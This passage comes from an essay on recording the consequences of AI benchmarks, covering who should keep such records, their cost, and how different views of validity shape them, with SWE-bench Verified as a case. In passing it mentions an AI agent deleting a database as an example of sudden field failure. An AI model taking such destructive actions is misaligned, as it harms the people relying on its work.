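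These figures overstate the neglect somewhat. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database that supplied most of the background information, so the median benchmark had no card, even if the information was published elsewhere. The maintenance field was also new and voluntary. The comparison between developers and outsiders is harder to explain away, because one of the fields is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are and takes seconds to record. If developers leave that out, they probably won't write a thoughtful paragraph on side effects.

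In school testing, too, few publishers reported consequences, even though the profession's own standards told them to. A voluntary record would probably fare no better. Requiring one would get the entries filled in, since a conference can refuse a paper and a leaderboard can refuse a benchmark, but it would probably also produce more boilerplate. Including indicators and withdrawal conditions gives some protection against this. If an entry reads "we will review 30 failures when a model passes 67%", anyone can check later whether the review took place, whereas "Misuse may cause harm" commits an author to nothing.

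Writing a careful record could burden small teams. If each record takes 40 hours, the 445 papers in Bean and colleagues' review would have needed 17,800 hours in total, nearly nine years of full-time work, and much of that would have gone into benchmarks that few people use. A single page that takes two hours would have taken 890 hours across all the papers. The *Standards* allow for a difference of this kind, since higher stakes may call for stronger evidence, and less may be acceptable when data are expensive to collect. A sensible rule would require the single page at release and a fuller record only when, say, several leading developers start to report the score. By then, the people who profit from the benchmark could pay for the fuller record. OpenAI could afford its audit of SWE-bench Verified, but a university group with one doctoral student probably could not have.

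Readers may take a completed form as evidence that the scores are sound. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of completeness does not assess rigour, and they give no grades or pass marks. A consequences record should not have them either. A count of filled fields would treat six entries that honestly report bad news the same as six that offer reassurance, even though the first set documents the benchmark better.

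### Authors, users or a third party

If authors keep the record, it will describe what they intended better than what happened. They also have an interest in their benchmark's popularity, which makes them poor judges of when to withdraw it. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it published the evidence against SWE-bench Verified even though it had made the benchmark and competed on it. But it was unusual in having engineers to spare and access to the leading models, and it acted when the best models were running out of fair problems to solve.

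Users have the data that authors lack, and under Standard 1.25 the responsibility is theirs. But a firm that chose the wrong coding model has little reason to announce it, and its contracts may forbid it to. The researchers at Princeton University recommend learning from aviation, where they credit anonymous, structured incident reports from crews with enormous gains in safety. Something similar might work for sudden failures, such as an agent that deletes a database. It would work less well for a mediocre model, whose shortcomings become clear slowly, and the programmer who reports them may not know whether a benchmark score influenced the purchase. Firms that want to investigate properly also have little guidance. NIST found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring when it held workshops on the subject in 2025.

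A third party can see patterns across many sources. In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but neither a benchmark's author nor a single customer would have noticed any of them. A third party can also run an audit test like the one that exposed score inflation in Texas, or organise a review by maintainers, as METR did.

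Third parties, though, need funding, and they have to guess at intentions that authors never wrote down. The government institutes seem like natural candidates, but the guidance they share, by NAAIMES, does not cover interpretation. They would need to agree on how to judge whether a score supports a claim before they could judge whether a flaw in the score had caused harm.

It makes more sense to divide the record among several parties than to make one responsible for all of it. At release, the benchmark's authors would write down its intended uses, its theory of action and the side effects they expect. Organisations that make large decisions based on the scores would report what happened afterwards. For the few benchmarks that influence many such decisions, a third party would collect the reports, investigate whether a flaw in the benchmark was responsible and recommend withdrawal when a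 condition is met. It could not enforce withdrawal, because nobody can stop people from running a public test. Withdrawal means that developers stop reporting the score and leaderboards stop listing it.

This arrangement would most help people who cannot run their own evaluations, such as patients who consult a chatbot at home. It would still depend on reports from large users, such as hospitals and software firms. Without those reports, the third party would have to pay for its own field studies and could afford few.

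### What each view of validity would require

People who hold the inclusive view, which counts every social consequence, would want all six entries for any benchmark that matters. They would look for side effects even when nobody suspected a flaw. They would count the junior programmers' loss of work against the use of the scores if anyone could show that the benchmark had contributed to it. They would also include the comparison with alternatives in LLJ Cards, since a benchmark with bad side effects may still be better than choosing models by reputation.

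On the traceability view, a consequence bears on validity only if a flaw in the measurement caused it, so the entry for observed effects matters most. An effect marked "yes" counts against the scores, and one marked "no" is a matter for whoever sets policy. An effect marked "not known" doesn't count as long as nobody investigates it, so the maker of a flawed benchmark could keep a clean record by never looking. A record for this view therefore needs a named investigator and a date beside every "not known". SWE-bench Verified would have carried a "not known" through the second half of 2025.

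People who separate what scores mean from how tests are used would split the record into two documents, roughly according to Kane's steps. A validity report would cover scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, which concern what the scores mean, so it would include leaked answers, unfair tests and the failure to measure readability. Whoever proposes a use would write the second document, covering the decision and its benefits and drawbacks. OpenAI could then have published a validity report on SWE-bench Verified without knowing anything about its customers. A firm choosing a coding model would need both documents and would probably have to write the second itself.
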